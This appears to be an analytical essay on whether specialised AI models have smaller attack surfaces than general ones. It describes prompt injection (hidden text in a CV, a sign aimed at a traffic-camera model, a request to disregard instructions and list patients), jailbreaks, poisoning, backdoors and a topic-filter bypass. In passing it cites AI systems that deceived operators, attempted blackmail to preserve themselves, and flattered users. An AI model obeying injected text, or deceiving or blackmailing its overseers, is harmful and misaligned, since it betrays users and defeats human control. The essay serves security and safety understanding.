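# Does narrowing an AI model's domain shrink its attack surface?

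## What an attack surface is and how a model is made narrow

The attack surface of a computer system is all the points where an attacker can put something in or get something out, weighted by the harm each point allows. Security engineers have used the idea since the early 2000s because software nearly always contains undiscovered mistakes, and having fewer such points gives attackers fewer ways to reach them. A server that listens on two network ports has a smaller attack surface than the same server listening on twenty.

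People now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. A general model, such as the one behind a chatbot, will attempt almost anything it is asked to do. A narrow model does one kind of task, such as reading chest X-rays or playing Go. Many argue that the narrow model must be safer because it has less to attack or misuse. Whether that follows depends on what "attack surface" means for a learned model, which attacks are being considered, and how the developer made the model narrow.

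### The measure in ordinary software

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, by Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), turned the idea into a procedure and tested it on mail and file-transfer servers. The procedure sorts what an attacker can use into methods, channels and stored data.

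A method is a piece of the program. It is an entry point if it receives data from outside and an exit point if it sends data out. Entry points can be indirect. When a login page sends a password to an authentication routine, that routine becomes an entry point too. Channels are the connections, such as network sockets, through which outsiders reach the program. Stored data means files, cookies and database records that both the program and the attacker can access. An attacker who can write to a file that the program later reads does not need to contact the program.

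A bare count would mislead, because some of these resources are worth far more to an attacker than others. Manadhata and colleagues therefore divide the damage that each resource allows by the effort of gaining access to it, and add up the results:

attack surface = ⟨ Σ damage/effort over methods, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over stored data ⟩

A method's potential damage depends on the privilege it runs with, and the effort needed to attack it depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that administrator privilege scores 5 for damage and ordinary privilege 3, while open access scores 1 for effort and access behind a login 3. Dividing damage by effort, an administrator-level method open to anyone adds 5/1 = 5 to the total, and an ordinary method behind a login adds 3/3 = 1.

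A large total means that an attacker could exploit any flaws in the program more easily and to worse effect, not that the program has many flaws. The measure is also meant for comparing similar systems, such as two mail servers or two versions of Windows, and an X-ray reader and a chatbot are not similar in that way. A total can also hide the easiest path into a system, which *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling attacks on AI assistants, scores separately from overall exposure. Closing nine of ten entry points reduces the total but leaves the easiest path open if it runs through the tenth.

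### What changes when the software is a learned model

To train a model, a developer supplies examples and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit them. These parameters determine the model's behaviour, in place of rules written line by line. The training examples are therefore part of the attack surface, as a kind of stored data that continues to affect the model's behaviour after training.

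Counting entry points is also less informative for a model than for conventional software. In daily use, an X-ray classifier may have a single entry point, the image. But there are 256^50,176 possible greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 shades, a number more than 120,000 digits long, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Any weakness lies somewhere among those possible images, not in a faulty line of code that a programmer could patch.

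*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A database engine treats commands and data differently, and programmers can enforce that separation so that nothing a customer types into a form runs as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far. Its developers' instructions and a stranger's email are both part of that text, so anything the model reads may work as an instruction.

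How much damage an attack does depends on what the model is connected to. An agent is a language model that software lets act through tools, for example by sending email or running code. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what an agent adds to a plain model's prompt, parameters and output: tools, memory, credentials for other systems, files, and links to other agents. It describes the attack surface as growing with the product of these additions, not their sum. This is plausible because a single hidden instruction may reach every tool, and memory can carry it into later sessions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points to access tokens with wider permissions than the task needs, which make even a small diversion of the agent serious.

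Some recent work leaves potential damage out of the definition. *Risky-Bench* (2026) defines an attack surface as an interface through which an adversary can influence an agent's behaviour. That suits the design of tests, but it would treat a calendar and a bank account alike. Damage must also stay in the definition because a model's answer can itself be the harm, even when the model has no tools or privileges.

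### The kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates predictive systems, which assign a label or number to an input, from generative systems, which produce content such as text or images. Someone attacking either kind of system may want to block other people's use of it (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity), or extract private data or the model itself (privacy). *Adversarial Machine Learning* adds a fourth goal for generative systems, getting around the owner's restrictions on outputs (misuse enablement).

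Whether a model is predictive or generative is separate from whether it is narrow or general. A biological design tool that proposes new proteins is generative but narrow, while a general language model can do predictive work such as judging whether a review is favourable.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Chooses an input so that the model makes a mistake it would not make on ordinary inputs | Changes too faint for a radiologist to see turn an X-ray reading from "pneumonia" to "healthy" |
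| Data poisoning | Plants material in the training data to change the model's behaviour | Wrongly labelled scans in a shared dataset teach a classifier to miss pneumonia |
| Backdoor | Poisons the data so that a hidden behaviour appears only with a chosen trigger | A classifier reads scans correctly unless they carry a small mark in one corner |
| Jailbreak | Finds an input that gets the model to do what its safety training tells it to refuse | A user presents a forbidden request as a scene in a play, and the chatbot answers it |
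| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in text that the model reads | A job applicant's CV contains invisible text telling the screening model to approve it |
| Misuse | Does harm with a model that works as designed | A swindler has a chatbot write a fluent, courteous letter and sends it to victims |

The CV, David C's example, is a case of indirect injection because the applicant never uses the screening system. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the hypothetical example of someone telling a badly secured hospital assistant to disregard its instructions and list the patients with a particular diagnosis. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* notes that attackers can also hide instructions in an image or its metadata. The same scan could thus carry faint noise meant for a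 classifier, or written instructions meant for a model that processes both images and text.

Defences against most of these attacks are developed by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that some cryptography has, so a new discovery may defeat a defence that works today. A fair test therefore uses adaptive attacks, which are new attacks designed against the particular defence, because replaying old attacks shows only whether the defence stops those.

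### Making a system fail and getting it to help

Someone trying to make an X-ray classifier miss a tumour exploits its weaknesses, while someone using a model to help with fraud relies on its strengths, and the fraud improves as the model's writing does. Making a model more reliable can therefore hinder the first kind of attack but help the second.

In a jailbreak, the attacker makes the safety training fail so that the rest of the model will do what they ask. A model without restrictions can be misused without a jailbreak. NIST's definition of misuse enablement covers only the evasion of restrictions, so it excludes this case, but the harm can be just as real.

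The distinction also affects what researchers can measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast adversarial images with jailbreaks. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack on a classifier, because "dog" is then the right answer. Researchers therefore limit the attacker to small changes, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and count the resulting errors. In a jailbreak, a forbidden answer counts as a success whatever the prompt was, so the attacker can use any wording and a limit on changes makes no sense. Someone also has to judge whether the answer was harmful.

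The attacker's powers also differ between image classifiers and language models. Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker who could retrain an image classifier would succeed trivially, since he could just train it to be inaccurate. Retraining is a serious attack on a language model, where the attacker wants information and does not mind spoiling the model's other abilities to get it.

### Four ways to make a model narrow

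El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, call a system general if outsiders can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. A recommendation system that only suggests videos is therefore specialised, even if it has trillions of parameters. They concede that tasks are hard to count, because a model that translates posts on a social network could be described as doing "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". Still, the definition allows two models to offer the public the same single service while differing greatly inside. Much of that difference comes from how the developer narrowed them.

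The most direct way to make a model narrow is to build it for one task from the start. For an X-ray classifier, the developer collects labelled scans and trains a network whose last layer gives one number for each finding. Such a network cannot write a sentence on request, because it accepts only images and outputs only those numbers.

Fine-tuning trains a general model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, perhaps several thousand conversations about appointments. This changes how the model tends to respond, but much of what it learned in its first, far larger round of training can remain, including flaws. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a ready-made model survived fine-tuning by the people who built on it.

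An operator can instead leave the general model unchanged and restrict how it is used. The operator uses a system prompt, which is text placed ahead of every conversation, to tell the model to discuss only appointments. Filters, often separate models, check the inputs and outputs. The aim, called scoping, is to make a general model answer only requests that belong to one job and refuse the rest. Because the parameters have not changed, anyone who gets past the prompt and the filters can use the whole general model.

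The remaining way to narrow a model is to remove knowledge or skills. A developer can leave a subject out of the training data or try to erase it from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Rando and colleagues recall that unlearning was once defined exactly, as making a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a given piece of data. Retraining without that piece achieves this. A whole subject has no exact boundary, because it is spread over many documents and overlaps with neighbouring subjects that the developer wants to keep. Even if a model fails to produce the information, its parameters may still hold it.

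Developers often combine these methods, but none of them determines what a system can access. That depends on least privilege, the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would typically give a deployed model access to its input data and the hardware it runs on, but not to the internet, the file system, the webcam or the keyboard.

### Three systems to compare

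Suppose a hospital has two AI systems. One is a classifier that its engineers built from scratch to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. The other is an appointments assistant, a general model restricted by a system prompt and filters. Many of the hospital's patients also use a general chatbot at home.

| | X-ray classifier | Appointments assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply inputs | Radiography staff and the systems that store and forward scans; earlier, whoever supplied and labelled the training scans | Patients; anyone whose text reaches it through a message or a record; earlier, authors of the general model's training data | Anyone with access; authors of the web pages and files it reads; earlier, authors of its training data |
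| What it can output | A score for pneumonia | Text, on appointments if the restrictions hold; requests to the booking system | Text and code on almost any subject, often images |
| What it knows | Patterns that link pixels to labels | Nearly everything the general model knows, plus the hospital's instructions and the records it may look up | Whatever it absorbed from a vast training set, plus what the user shares |
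| What it can act on | Nothing directly; a radiologist reads the score | The appointments calendar, and any other system the hospital connects | Nothing in a plain chat; with tools, the user's accounts and files |

The classifier has learned little, and some of it may be wrong. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes X-ray models that perform strongly but can rely on spurious correlations, using features that happen to accompany a disease in the training scans but are not signs of it.

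Real assistants resemble the one in the table, and their jobs expand over time. According to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*, the medical-records company Epic launched its agent Emmie in August 2025 to help patients with tasks such as scheduling and payments, and has since added a version that answers questions about their health. Reid Health (2026), an American health system, introduced Emmie in May and told patients that its answers draw on their medical records.

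Epic also lets patients book by text message without logging in to a portal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic unveils AI-powered scheduling tool for patients*. In Manadhata's terms, removing the login lowers the effort needed to reach an entry point, though the model's job stays just as narrow.

The bottom row of the table depends more on the operator's choices than on the model. The test case in *MATRA* is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on a computer, read and write files, browse the web and keep a memory between sessions. The same general model could run OpenClaw, the hospital's assistant, or a chat window with no tools.

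## The case that specialised models are safer

Several researchers argue that a general model's breadth is itself a danger, even when the operator keeps the model away from tools, files and accounts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make this case in the most detail. They read the European Union's AI Act as restricting some specialised models more tightly than general ones, and compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on an eye.

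Other writers reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. In his May 2024 essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier suggested narrow models as a protection against prompt injection. He returned to the idea with Barath Raghavan in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for specialised tools in an October 2025 New York Times essay, which The Straits Times reprinted as *Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential*. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes such tools as an alternative to AI that people could no longer control. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

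The case for specialised models involves three claims that are easy to confuse. A narrow model may give an attacker fewer ways in. It may be able to do less harm, whatever the cause. And it may be easier to check before anyone relies on it. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a model with a single input could control a dam, and a harmless model could be impossible to test thoroughly.

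The writers also fear different things. Some fear an attacker, who searches for the one input that breaks a system. Others fear loss of control, which can happen without an attacker when the system itself pursues something its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop.

| | Fewer ways in | Less harm within reach | Easier checking | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and colleagues | Fewer parameters, shorter inputs, cleaner data | Few privileges for each part | Engineers test and specify each part separately | Attackers |
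| Schneier, alone and with Raghavan | No channel for hidden commands | Unusual requests go to a person | – | Attackers |
| Marcus | – | The system cannot deceive or blackmail | – | The system's own misbehaviour |
| Aguirre | – | The system lacks something it would need to escape control | Its scope is predictable | Loss of control |

### Fewer ways in

Developers make models general by training very large ones on material from all over the web. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a model's size, the length of its inputs and the mixture of its data each help attackers.

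Larger models are harder to protect from poisoning because the usual defence is to discard training contributions that lie far from the rest, and honest contributions spread out as the number of parameters grows. Suppose, to simplify, that each training example pushes on every parameter and that honest pushes vary by about 1 unit per parameter. With d parameters, an honest example lies about √d units from the average, which is 10 units for 100 parameters and 1,000 units for a million. A filter that keeps the honest examples must accept anything up to that distance. In the million-parameter model, a poisoner can therefore aim all 1,000 units in the one direction that does the most damage, while the honest pushes are scattered across the parameters and largely cancel out.

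Privacy is also harder to protect in large models, for a related reason. The leading protection, differential privacy, adds random noise during training so that the finished model reveals almost nothing about any one person's record. Every parameter needs some noise, so the total grows with the size of the model. Developers of large models therefore have to accept a greater loss of accuracy or weaker protection.

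These arguments favour small models, and they favour narrow ones only where a single task needs fewer parameters than many tasks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition of a specialised system sets no limit on its size, but narrow models are often much smaller in practice. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Aguirre's chapter *Engineering the future*. However, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found that some narrow skills are hard to learn without broader training, so developers cannot always count on a narrow model being smaller.

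Input length matters more for jailbreaks than the number of parameters. A chatbot's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Users fill it with examples and instructions to adapt the model, and an attacker can use the same space to steer the model past its safety training. The hospital's appointments assistant could manage with a window of a few messages, but other narrow jobs need a long one. A model that only summarises contracts, for example, has to read the whole contract, including any sentence the other side planted in it.

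The point about mixed data is the most closely tied to generality. A model that does many tasks needs varied training data, so its developer gathers huge numbers of web pages, some from dubious sources. Almost nothing looks out of place in a crawl of the whole web, whereas a photograph of a foot stands out in a collection of chest X-rays. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite theoretical work linking varied training data to vulnerability. However, a narrow collection helps only with material that looks odd, and a chest X-ray with a false label looks like all the others.

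Schneier is concerned with the kind of input a model accepts. In the 1960s, people could make free calls from American pay phones by playing a 2,600-hertz tone, because the network carried its own commands on the same line as callers' voices. AT&T could block particular tricks, but the weakness remained until a redesign moved commands to a separate channel. Language models have the same flaw because they receive instructions and data as one stream. Schneier imagines a general model that monitors traffic cameras, and someone who holds up a carefully worded sign telling it to ignore a particular number plate. A narrower vision model that can read plates has no way to take the sign as an instruction, and Schneier writes that "maybe" it would be better to use one.

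Schneier's is the strongest argument about entry points because it describes how narrowing can rule out a whole kind of attack, while the others describe only how it makes attacks harder. It applies to narrow models that take no instructions, such as the hospital's X-ray classifier, but not to the hospital's appointments assistant, which is still a language model.

Schneier and Raghavan take up that harder case with the example of an AI agent that serves customers at a drive-through restaurant. They suspect that an agent can have only two of three qualities: speed, intelligence and security. A drive-through needs speed and security, so they would train the agent narrowly on the language of ordering food and have it refer anything else to a manager. They do not know whether anyone can build a language model that is immune to prompt injection, so the design depends on the manager. Requests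 within the agent's domain can still cause trouble. Schneier and Raghavan mention a story about a Taco Bell system that crashed when a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water.

### Less harm within reach

Engineers divide complex software into modules with one job each, which lets them apply least privilege to each module. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that if a module turns out to be flawed, hacked or backdoored, its restricted privileges limit the harm. They liken this to the separation of powers in a constitution. They cite the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's online email service as a warning about the opposite approach. They argue that Microsoft's cloud services are so closely connected that an intruder may endanger even customers who use only some of them.

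El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that a module with few privileges can still be very dangerous. If other software sends a language model's output directly as email replies, an attacker can use the model to spread a spam worm. A recommendation algorithm only suggests content, but it can threaten democracies if people act on the hate speech it amplifies. In both cases, the harm happens when people or software act on the output, so somebody has to check it first, as the radiologist in the hospital does by comparing the classifier's score with the scan.

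Marcus argues that a narrow system cannot perform some harmful acts at all. He points to studies in which generative AI deceived its operators, tried blackmail when its own survival was at stake, and responded in a way that could lead to murder. He writes that AlphaFold and Waymo's driverless cars "won't misbehave that way because their operating parameters are much narrower."

He is very probably right about those acts. A blackmailer needs to know a secret, understand why its exposure would hurt, and send a message, whereas AlphaFold takes in a sequence of amino acids and returns the positions of atoms. But none of Marcus's examples involves an attacker, so his claim leaves open whether someone could fool a Waymo car or misuse AlphaFold's predictions. A car can also kill people without deceiving anyone, which is why Waymo publishes a record of its crashes. Safety is a supporting point in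 his essay. He prefers specialised tools mainly because they are often more effective, and in a post about the essay, *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he confines the argument to the near term.

### Aguirre's three properties

AGI usually stands for "artificial general intelligence", but Aguirre reads the letters as three separate properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system takes many steps or complex actions with little human oversight. A general one has a wide scope, performs tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. An intelligent one matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Aguirre rates AlphaFold as strong in intelligence and driverless cars as strong in autonomy, but neither as general. GPT-4 is strong only in generality.

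He thinks the main source of danger is the combination of all three properties, because it makes people so effective and would allow machines to replace them wholesale. His proposed rules therefore get stricter as a system has more of these properties. In the table below, a safety case is a documented argument that a system's risk stays under a stated level.

| Properties in which the system is strong | Before training | Before release |
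|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |

Aguirre would also ban any model above a fixed computation limit until countries agreed to lift it. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for harm even without proof of fault. They could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, his terms for lacking intelligence, generality or autonomy.

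Each missing property leaves people with some control. A passive system provides information, and a person decides what to do with it. A weak system is not clever enough to plan an elaborate deception. For narrow systems, the argument rests on predictability, which Aguirre divides into scope (the areas in which a system operates), behaviour (the kinds of things it does) and results (its actual outputs). No human could predict a top chess program's moves, but it will only play chess, so only its results are unpredictable. All three can be unpredictable in a general model. GPT-4, for example, was trained to generate text but developed abilities that its trainers neither intended nor foresaw.

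Part of this is true by definition, since Aguirre describes predictable scope as "just another way to define narrow AI". Selling a model for one purpose therefore doesn't show that it is narrow in his sense. His legal definition is stricter and requires that developers designed and trained the system for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. The hospital's classifier would meet this definition, but the appointments assistant probably would not, because its underlying model learned far more than appointments. He applies a similar test to passivity, which must hold "even under modest modification", so a chatbot that a programmer could easily turn into an agent would not count as passive.

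The boundaries are hard to maintain, and Aguirre notes that pushing a system very far in one property tends to raise the others. Driving is nominally a narrow task, and fairly small systems can do it fairly reliably, but he thinks that doing it reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world. Researchers also draw the boundaries in different places. Aguirre classes MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, as strongly general. El-Mhamdi and colleagues go by what outsiders can request, so they could reasonably call it specialised.

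Aguirre uses the name "Tool AI" for systems that avoid the full combination and stay under human control. He does not call them safe. The contrast he draws is between a chainsaw and a pet tiger: the chainsaw can injure people badly, but it will not turn on its owner. He concedes several risks:

- A capable tool could give malicious people expertise that they now have to hire. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today must find chemists and persuade them to help. If a developer releases a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove its safeguards.
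- Systems that imitate people make scams more effective and deepfakes more common. Aguirre lists image generators among the systems that are not general, so this risk does not require a general model.
- Companies can use AI to manipulate people and hold their attention, as addictive feeds already do.
- Automation could displace many workers even if nobody builds AGI.
- Narrow systems may have weaknesses in unusual cases that attackers can exploit, and Aguirre attributes these weaknesses to narrowness itself.

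*Keep the Future Human* also makes an exception to its own tiers, and suggests that an expert AI system for virology should probably face stricter rules "even if narrow and passive". The exception is necessary because the tiers rank systems mainly by how hard they would be to control. A virology tool that obeys every instruction is easy to control, and the danger comes from the person giving the instructions.

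### Easier checking

A narrow component is easier to study because its job is easier to state. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint. It does nothing else, and researchers have been able to examine it thoroughly for decades. Engineers can test such a component, and sometimes prove it correct, without considering the rest of the system. They can also keep several independent versions of it, so the system keeps working if one fails.

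The greatest benefit comes from a precise specification, a statement of what a module does well and what it cannot do safely. Modern programming languages let programmers write parts of a specification into the code, and the computer checks those parts before the program runs. Aguirre wants similar guarantees to limit what autonomous AI can do. Each guarantee would consist of a probability and a reason to believe it, and he hopes that mathematical proof will eventually supply the reasons.

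SHA-256 is a short published algorithm, though, while an X-ray classifier consists of millions of learned numbers. The classifier's engineers can specify the image size and the score range, but they trained a model because they cannot write down exactly which patterns of pixels indicate pneumonia. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that learning systems do not suit this kind of specification and describe two obstacles that remain even for a narrow task.

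One difficulty is complexity. A formal specification is a program that checks whether any candidate program does the job properly, and its complexity is the length of the shortest such program. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report a conjecture that, for many tasks, this length would exceed a million lines of code. The AI Act is 144 pages long and is still far from a formal specification.

The other obstacle is that people disagree about what correct content moderation would be, so nobody can prove that a moderation system is correct. Cryptographic methods can prove that a company ran the model it promised to run, or trained it on permitted data, but not that the model's decisions were right. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would handle such cases by specifying who decides and how, as societies do with criminal punishment. They cite WeBuildAI, a system for allocating food donations in which donors, recipients,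 volunteers and the organising charity all have a vote.

Some of these writers hope to recover the benefits of generality by combining parts that people can check. Aguirre credits the idea partly to Eric Drexler, who developed it as "Comprehensive AI Services" in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. No single part of such a system would come close to AGI, though the whole might be general and very capable. But checking the parts separately would leave their connections unchecked. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that an attacker who tricks one module through another can gain privileges that neither should have provided. Researchers now address this problem with design patterns for agents.

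### The arguments for generality

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also answer the main arguments against specialisation. Sociologists have long criticised factory work that reduces people to one repeated movement, because it harms their health and robs their work of meaning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that software does not suffer in this way, so the objection does not apply to machines. Economists note that a company can gain by owning its whole supply chain or by linking its products, as Microsoft and Google do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that this may benefit the company, and that a country might want such independence for security, but they doubt that it benefits those who come to depend on the general system.

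The statistical objection is harder to dismiss. Large models trained on all sorts of data have performed spectacularly, and there is a theorem that may help to explain why. In the 1950s Charles Stein proved that someone who estimates three or more unrelated quantities can do better by estimating them together. Suppose a laboratory measures three such quantities once each, with random errors of variance 1, and obtains 3, 2 and 1. The natural estimates are those same numbers. A formula that Stein later published with Willard James multiplies them all by a common factor:

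estimate = (1 − (k − 2) / S) × measurement

Here k is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared measurements. With k = 3 and S = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, the factor is 1 − 1/14, or about 0.93, and the estimates become 2.79, 1.86 and 0.93. Whatever the true values are, this method has a smaller total squared error on average than using the raw measurements. By analogy, a model that learns from every subject could outperform a collection of specialists.

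However, the theorem concerns total error, and an individual estimate can become worse, so it guarantees no improvement for a hospital that cares only about pneumonia. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't account for computing resources, and a general method may need far more of them than the specialised methods it outperforms.

Their more important reply is that the theorem assumes the data is safe to learn from. Pooling data makes it easier to identify a person by combining facts from different sources. It also lets a poisoner in one place affect results elsewhere. In the formula above, every estimate depends on S, so a false value for one quantity shifts the estimates of the other two. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the practical example of recommendation systems, which learn about each user from similar users. This, they argue, has given fake accounts enormous influence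 over what billions of people see. But a recommendation system is specialised by their own definition. It is exposed because it learns from a vast number of strangers, and a system with only one job can do that as readily as a chatbot.

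## The case that narrowing moves the risk instead of removing it

Sceptics of specialisation make two separate arguments, both drawn from specialised systems that are still exposed to attack, such as recommendation algorithms. Some argue that narrow systems break as easily as general ones and often have weaker protection. Others argue that the danger depends on who can supply a system's inputs, what information it holds and what its output can trigger, rather than on its subject. A person can accept either argument and reject the other. For instance, an engineer might think a certain narrow model almost impossible to fool and still refuse to connect it to a bank account.

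### Narrow systems break too

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* makes this argument most plainly. According to the essay, people who doubt that AGI is near often dismiss the worst risks of AI too. Yet an expert who wants to build a new biological weapon needs only a model with strong biological abilities, and a large cyber attack does not require general intelligence either. Because AI has so far improved unevenly, Transformer expects the first harms to whole societies to come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else".

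The essay does not always distinguish a narrow model from a narrow ability. One of its examples is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose flattery of users may have played a part in several suicides. GPT-4o is a general model, so the example shows that a single ability can do harm, but it is not evidence about models that have only one ability.

Biological design tools are a better example, because many of them are useless outside biology. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment that marked 13 of 57 leading tools as a high concern for misuse. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, argues that the usual protections do not fit such tools. Safety rules for AI were developed around chatbots and rely on refusals and content filters, but a tool that takes in a genetic sequence and returns a prediction has no conversation in which to refuse. Governments can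 hope to control the largest language models through the scarce hardware needed to train them, but a small team can build many biological tools with modest computers and open data, and nobody can recall a tool once the team has published it.

Developers are unlikely to fill the gap on their own. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) points out that academics are under pressure to publish quickly, that those who build biological models often lack biosecurity expertise, and that they have no standard method for evaluating the risk. But these weaknesses come from how people build and release the tools, not from narrowness itself. A developer could, for example, keep a biological model on its own servers and vet the users.

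Researchers who study robustness, or how well a system performs when someone is trying to make it fail, have a more direct objection. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose the board game Go because it looked like an unusually easy place to defend an AI system. Go programs play far better than any human. The rules give an attacker only a limited set of moves each turn, and because Go is a contest, a program should not have to play worse to play more safely. The researchers also knew one attack in advance, and it was simple enough that novices could learn to counter it. All three of their defences still failed against newly trained attackers.

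If narrowness and skill do not produce robustness in Go, it is hard to see why they would in radiology. Rando and colleagues similarly complain that, after a decade of research, even the artificial problem of making image classifiers resist small changes to pixels remains largely unsolved.

But Rando and colleagues also give the best argument for specialised models. Because a classifier has a definite task, researchers can have a computer search for the strongest attack, and for some defences they can prove a limit on what any attack within certain bounds will achieve. A general language model has no single task to secure, and people still find better attacks on it than automated searches do. Rando and colleagues see little hope of building defences for such models on firm principles. The failure to secure classifiers therefore suggests that both kinds of model are hard to defend and that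 the general one is harder.

Another reply is that even if a narrow system fails, it is unlikely to have the general knowledge it would need to escape human control, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues. The paper suggests that a general model which takes no actions of its own could write the training data for a narrow one, in a field chosen to teach it no expertise in persuasion or hacking. Transformer concedes that loss of control is a risk only with AGI. Even among biological tools, the sceptics' best case, *AI and biosecurity* holds that only a small set of advanced models currently needs oversight. The dangerous narrow models may be exceptions that regulators can list by field, as Aguirre does with virology.

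These replies succeed against the claim that narrow and general models are equally dangerous. They do little to address the risk of an attacker altering a patient's scan, which can make a classifier miss a tumour even if the classifier could never escape human control.

### Topic is the wrong thing to measure

Engineers who secure AI agents pay little attention to an agent's domain. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private information, exposure to text that the attacker can write, and a way to send information out. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users to avoid the combination because nobody knows how to stop these attacks reliably. He is scornful of filters sold as catching 95% of them, since that rate is unacceptable in web security.

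Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes inputs that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private details so it can book and pay. Meta would have the user confirm every reservation or deposit, and would stop the agent from visiting web addresses it had composed itself.

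The hospital's appointments assistant has all three properties. It reads messages from patients, looks up their records and changes the calendar. A general chatbot in a plain chat window has at most the first two, and only when its user pastes in a suspicious web page or a private letter. By this standard, the narrower system is more exposed. This holds only if the chat window cannot send data out, which is easy to get wrong. Willison notes that an agent can leak information just by loading an image from the web or showing a link for the user to click.

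*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a booking assistant whose only defence is a filter that rejects requests unrelated to booking. A user can get past it by asking for a table and, in the same message, for the allergies that other customers have recorded, because the filter accepts or rejects the message as a whole. An attack can also stay on topic, as when a hotel's description tells the assistant to book the expensive suite for a guest who wanted a simple room. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that as long as the user's request concerns booking, the assistant is as vulnerable as it was without the filter.

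Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do think topic matters for a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot. Its reference material comes from inside the company, and a login can stop customers from accessing one another's orders. Much of the remaining risk is that someone coaxes the chatbot into saying something absurd or insulting and publishes a screenshot. They therefore consider keeping the chatbot on the subject of furniture the largest problem in this case. A topic limit helps in cases like this one, where the harm is an off-topic answer.

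OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers companies a similar way to compare agents. The "reachable surface" covers the data and systems an agent can access and the actions it can take. The "effective blast radius" is the harm that remains possible despite the security controls. The "maximum completed effect" is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another person or system must make a decision. Suppose an agent summarises customers' cases and drafts replies. Having a person approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read the sensitive records.

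Manadhata's formula for measuring a program's attack surface does not include the program's purpose, so narrowing that purpose does not by itself reduce the measured attack surface.

These frameworks mainly concern outsiders who hijack someone else's agent. Meta warns that its rule does not cover help a model might give attackers, or an agent's own mistakes. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, extends the argument to misuse. Its leading example is phishing, in which an email lures its victim to a harmful web page or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and that the recipient should follow a link. The model that writes it never receives the linked page, so the only way to make it refuse phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main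 defences where attackers use the output, for example in email scanners. They allow a few exceptions for outputs that are harmful whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children.

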